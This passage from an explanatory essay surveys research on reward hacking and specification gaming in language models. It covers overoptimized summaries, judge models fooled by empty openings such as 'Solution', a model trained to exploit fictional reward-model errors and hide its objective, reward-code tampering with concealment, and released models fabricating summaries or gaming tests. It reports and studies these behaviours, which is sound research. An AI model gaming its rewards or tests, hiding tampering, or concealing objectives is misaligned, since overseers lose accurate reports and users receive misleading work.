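Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that something was wrong. Wen and colleagues think most gaming is this easy to notice, because a developer who reads a few outputs will spot an unreadable summary or a bloated answer. Misleading persuasion makes this check less reliable, since developers are also people with limited time. Companies use crowdsourced votes both to train models and to measure their progress, so a model that gets better at misleading voters will appear to have improved.

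Probes that inspect a model's internal activity may not help much either. An earlier probe identified the sabotaged programs written by the model with the hidden trigger almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues adapted and improved that probe, but it did little better than guessing at identifying their own model's incorrect programs. One possible reason is that the model did not represent its mistakes as mistakes, so the probe had nothing to detect. A model can produce a convincing wrong answer without representing it as wrong, just as the robot hand could appear to grasp without any representation that the grasp was false.

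Byrnes has argued that failures of this kind are fixable as long as people eventually notice them. Developers of reinforcement-learning agents already run the agent, see what it does wrong and change the reward or the environment. They could reward the boat for passing points along the course. If a system writes impressive papers that don't hold up, they could check each paper before rewarding it, or undo the training if they later regretted the reward. This would make rewards rarer, and Byrnes's argument assumes that future systems will be able to learn from rare rewards.

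These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Wen's is about people who must judge an answer as soon as they read it, while Byrnes's allows any amount of time for the truth to emerge. The shopping experiment supports both. People who used the misleading chatbot rated it well straight after the conversation but much lower once they learned whether the product met their requirement. Training on those later judgments produced a much more honest chatbot. Similarly, OpenAI's tests before release missed GPT-4o's flattery, but users exposed it within days.

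Wen's experiment also shows that the problem can be caught without relying on reading the answers. Checking them against the answer key showed that accuracy hadn't improved, however good the arguments looked. Counting the letters chosen would have shown that the starting model nearly always picked B. That Wen and colleagues missed this supports their point that developers overlook things, but it also shows that some gaming that can't be seen in a single answer is easy to spot when many answers are examined together.

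Presenting an answer's faults along with its merits can help people judge it without an answer key. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. This share was very high when people saw only an answer's merits, and lowest when they saw both merits and faults. RLHF on approval would tend to push a model towards presenting only the merits, so a developer would have to ask for the faults as well.

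In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants with a record of being helpful changed people's minds more than those with a record of being unhelpful. Users therefore do respond to bad advice once they recognize it. But the assistants were no more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones, so an assistant that is usually right could mislead people very effectively when it is wrong.

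Byrnes accepts that the proposed remedy works only on failures that people notice. A company may well leave an error in place if customers never discover it, because the error wouldn't stop the company from making money. Byrnes also expects the whole method to fail eventually, once systems can anticipate their developers' corrections and plan around them. Long before that, each round of repairs will remove only the misleading answers that people noticed, as Ngo and colleagues warned about penalties.

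How much this matters depends on whether the user is likely to discover a wrong answer later. A shopper learns whether a television has 8K resolution soon after it arrives, and a faulty program may crash the first time it receives an unusual input. Someone who reads that open-access journals add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy may never have a reason to check, in which case the developer will receive no complaint.

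## Whether exploits stay human in form as optimization grows

Most of the exploits described so far are things people do too, such as agreeing, flattering, bluffing and making up evidence. On the combined view, they look human because training never took the model far from human text. A model trained harder, or without a KL penalty, should sometimes reach exploits that no person would use. Researchers had already seen this happen by 2020.

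### Summaries that fell apart

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes language models trained with RLHF to summarize Reddit posts. To find out how far they could optimize the reward model's score, the researchers trained models with KL penalties of different strengths, and raters compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

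In one post, a tenant wrote about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month. A heavily optimized model began its summary with "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", then swore and ended with "pls halp". All eight published samples from this model contain a triple question mark, the word "pls" and the same swear word.

Nobody writes summaries like this, but people on Reddit do misspell words, swear and beg for advice, and the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. The model's KL divergence from the starting model was about 250, far above the 20.7 for a model that always produced the one-in-a-billion gibberish in the worked example about bulls. The researchers deliberately weakened the penalty, but they did not design the reward model to score this style highly.

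### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls as optimization continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

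The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses its entire gain by twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores and less decline. The size of the language model mattered less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

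Even with N = 60,000, best-of-N has a KL divergence of only about 10, so it is much less likely than reinforcement learning to produce text as strange as the Reddit summaries.

In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The model settled at a smaller divergence, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalized model at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage only by limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

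Simple random errors in the reward would slow the gain in quality but not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training examples, the reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. The researchers thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

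The curve does not measure sycophancy, because the gold score defines what counts as good. If that score reflected raters' belief in the myth about bulls, the story about blood would count as a good answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture the gap between what raters choose and what people want, citing the robot hand as an example. A chatbot at the top of the curve could therefore still be thoroughly sycophantic. More comparisons would delay the broken text, but would also make the reward model reproduce its raters' shared mistakes more accurately.

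*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Penalizing long answers did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the gain in quality is roughly proportional to

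√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. They derived this from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. They then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and it accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

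Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which by this law supports twice the divergence but only 1.4 times the gain. Taken literally, a divergence of 250 would require about e²⁵⁰ comparisons, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a direct reweighting of answers. The law is probably too strict for reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found needs much more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Even so, collecting more ratings looks like a slow way to make strong optimization safe.

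### Strange exploits that nobody planned

Newer systems still produce degenerate text by accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a second language model, given each question and a reference answer, judged whether the trained model's response matched the reference. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

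Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, the judge from the failed run accepted "Thought process:" 67 percent of the time. GPT-4o accepted the same response 29 percent of the time, and Claude 4 less than 1 percent. A Llama 3 judge with 70 billion parameters accepted a single colon 77 percent of the time. Adding 20,000 examples of empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data reduced its error rate on these responses almost to zero.

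Answering with only the word "Solution" is hardly a human form of exploit, since no student would expect full marks for it. But the model could find it easily, because many ordinary solutions begin with that word and the model only had to stop there. An answer that people would almost never give can be a small change from a common one, which makes it easier for reinforcement learning to reach.

OpenAI ran into a milder case with ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company traced the habit to a reward it had used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses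 but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Its responses therefore averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

The habit also spread to answers that this reward had never scored. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the goblin habit too. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to curb the habit there.

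People write readable sentences about goblins, but nobody listing ways to please a user would have thought of goblins. Optimizing for a flawed reward can therefore favor an arbitrary feature of human text long before the optimization is strong enough to make the text incoherent.

### High scores without skill

Byrnes has pointed out that a language model optimized hard against its reward model, with no KL penalty, finds tricks that score highly but show no dangerous competence. Byrnes gives the example of a model that just prints "bean" over and over.

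The boat's exploit, by contrast, took well-timed steering. The game's rules awarded points for those targets, so a more skilful agent would have scored higher. The Reddit summaries took no comparable skill, because their high scores came from a reward model's errors on text unlike its training data. The closest older case is the Pong agent with its endless volleys, though even that agent needed enough skill to keep the ball in play.

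This is a problem for anyone who simply equates the two kinds of evidence. Both fit the definition of specification gaming, but classical gaming worries people largely because a more capable agent can become better at doing the wrong thing. A model that produces broken text has become worse at everything except scoring, and anyone can see it. The boat's exploit was both skilful and strange, whereas in the chatbots discussed so far, the skilful exploits have looked human and the inhuman ones have mostly looked broken.

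However, Byrnes's observation depends on the kind of reward. A learned reward model can give its highest score to nonsense, whereas a program that runs code and checks the output will reject nonsense unless it happens to pass. Strong optimization against such checks favours competence, including competence at passing them dishonestly. A model could also find exploits that are both strange and skilful if it knew exactly where its reward was wrong, which it might learn by reading.

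### Changing what a model has read

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reading about reward hacking affects a model. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents, one in which Claude often games its rewards and one in which it never does. The documents discuss gaming without showing examples of it. The researchers trained several base models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited a little cheating, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications.

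The largest model gamed 4.7 percent of the tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1 percent after training on claims that Claude games its rewards, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on claims that Claude doesn't. A separate model from Anthropic's Haiku line started at 4.1 percent and went to 7.2 percent after the first kind of training and 2.9 percent after the second. The other models followed the same pattern, except that gaming did not rise in one of them and did not fall in the smallest, which often failed to write a relevant answer.

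In the formula for an ideally trained model, what the model has read can contribute to gaming in the same way as a flawed reward. Going from 4.7 to 9.1 percent roughly doubles the odds of gaming. A change in the reward would have the same effect if β times the extra reward for gaming rose by 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2.

The documents also changed sycophancy. After a short round of training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model that had read about gaming agreed more often with users' political views, and the one that had read the opposite agreed less often. The model that had read about gaming tried to overwrite a program's tests in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for a model that had read neither set of documents. Reading about gaming also made the models more likely to reason about reward in their private notes, which fits Turner's revised view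 that a model trained on text could learn to think about reward from what it reads.

More realistic later training brought the test overwriting back to about zero and weakened the effects on milder gaming and sycophancy, though some of these effects survived. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They used 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other, all on a single theme, so a few articles in a normal training collection would presumably have much less influence.

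### Exploits that a model learned as facts

A second Anthropic experiment went further and taught a model about specific errors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to Python code that names variables in a style most Python programmers avoid. They supposedly give lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake articles, memos and paper abstracts describing these errors, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the errors.

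The model also exploited the other five much more often, although this later training had not rewarded it for doing so. In a further test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error, such as a liking for needless blocks of code, and then asked about a different article. The model often worked the new error into its answer. It did this more for errors attributed to reward models than for the supposed tastes of mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it had not simply become more suggestible.

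Copies of the model that weren't trained on the fake documents but went through the same later training exploited the held-out and newly reported errors much less. The model therefore needed both the documents, which taught it what reward models rate highly, and the later training, which made it act on that knowledge.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Their model also exploited the five held-out errors. A version trained only to copy high-scoring answers did not generalize this way. Blank and colleagues had found a similar difference with OLMo 3's sycophancy.

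These results count against the view that a model trained on human text will have only human faults. People don't normally flatter a cook by adding chocolate to a curry recipe. The model got the idea from text, but learned it as a fact about its reward, not as a habit to imitate. Human text can therefore lead a model to an exploit by providing either behavior to imitate or information about the reward, and an exploit based on information about the reward need not resemble anything people do.

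The experiment doesn't show that models do this without help. The errors were fictional, the documents described them explicitly, and later training rewarded the model dozens of times for acting on them. A model outside the experiment would have to learn about real errors, but it plausibly could, because researchers publish them. The paper by Zhao and colleagues, for example, lists the exact strings that fool a judge.

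Such an exploit may also be hard to trace by only talking to the model. Anthropic asked four teams, none of which knew how the model had been trained, to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the training data and succeeded, one of them after 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model, which had also learned to conceal its objective, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

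### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes an experiment on whether one kind of gaming leads to another. The researchers built a series of training tasks that rewarded cheating, from echoing users' political views in the early tasks to more serious dishonesty in later ones, such as altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, without training it on what to do there.

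The model that had gone through the series changed the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and in seven of them it also hid what it had done. A model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. When the researchers trained the sycophancy out, tampering became much rarer but did not stop.

The series began with flattery, an obviously human fault, and ended with tampering, which has nothing to do with pleasing anyone. It is weak evidence that flattery alone leads to tampering, because the model also practised other kinds of cheating in between. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private space to plan. Anthropic made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave.

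### Gaming by frontier models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models that companies had already released. The researchers built the opportunities to cheat but did not train the models to take them. In four of the eight tests, the model could

- ask friendly customers to rate its service but not hostile ones;
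- reach a sales quota by recording a sale that didn't count;
- make up a summary of an article when the file was empty;
- write a program that passed every test, including one whose expected answer was wrong.

Every frontier model gamed most of the tests at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Explicitly telling the models not to use the exploit reduced gaming in nearly all of them but did not eliminate it. Companies have since released stronger models, so these rates describe an earlier generation.

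The researchers also compared four open models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, largely on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. Gaming rose in all four later versions, by 32 to 170 percent. On average it rose about fourfold in the programming tests and by 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase probably reflects ability, because the earlier versions struggled more with complicated tasks and so had less chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for similar exploits in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that led to such exploits.

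This is good evidence that gaming can grow with reinforcement learning even when no rater's approval is involved, but poor evidence about the form that gaming takes. The exploits in these tests are familiar office misconduct, but the researchers had to think of each one beforehand to count it. If a model found an exploit nobody had imagined, the tests might have missed it.

### The boat race in text

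Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games designed in 2017 to test reinforcement learning agents. Each game has an observed reward that the agent can earn and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, a simpler game similar to CoastRunners, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress around the track. The models received the grid as text and a list of possible moves, but no explanation of the goal.

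Without further training, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares and noted in its reasoning that it was doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it was on a circuit and completed laps. OpenAI had hoped to give the CoastRunners agent this "common sense" about races, which Qwen's model presumably learned from text.

Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's loop reward hacking, but this is doubtful because the loop earned an observed reward of 9.4, while the intended laps earned 24.1. A behaviour that scores worse than the intended one is poor play rather than an exploit. A similar doubt applies to another game, which penalises a short cut only when a supervisor is present. The models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

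Çağatan and Zhao's training results are clearer. They used reinforcement learning on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum, with no gap between observed and hidden scores. After training on Boat Race, they stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile. The two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero, compared with about 50 for steady laps. The game's designers left this loophole open on purpose, but nobody showed it to the models.

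Models that had read a vast amount of human text ended up with much the same exploit as the agent in CoastRunners. Their loop is a simple example of an exploit that is competent but inhuman. The models had to read the grid and choose valid moves, so they were not producing broken text, yet a human player would not settle into the same loop.

Going back and forth was not clearly the best way to earn reward, though. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned slightly more by completing laps than the trained models did by going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the trained models never tried a full lap. These models could already read the grid well enough to head for the nearest points, and training strengthened that habit before they found anything better. In this game, the flaw in the reward made the exploit possible, and the models' existing abilities determined which behaviour they learned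 first.

On a related game, the model kept the same exploit despite several standard remedies, which were giving credit for individual steps, prompting it to explore and showing it more of its own past moves. Plain instructions did more for an untrained model in Boat Race. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, an instruction the agent in CoastRunners could not have understood.
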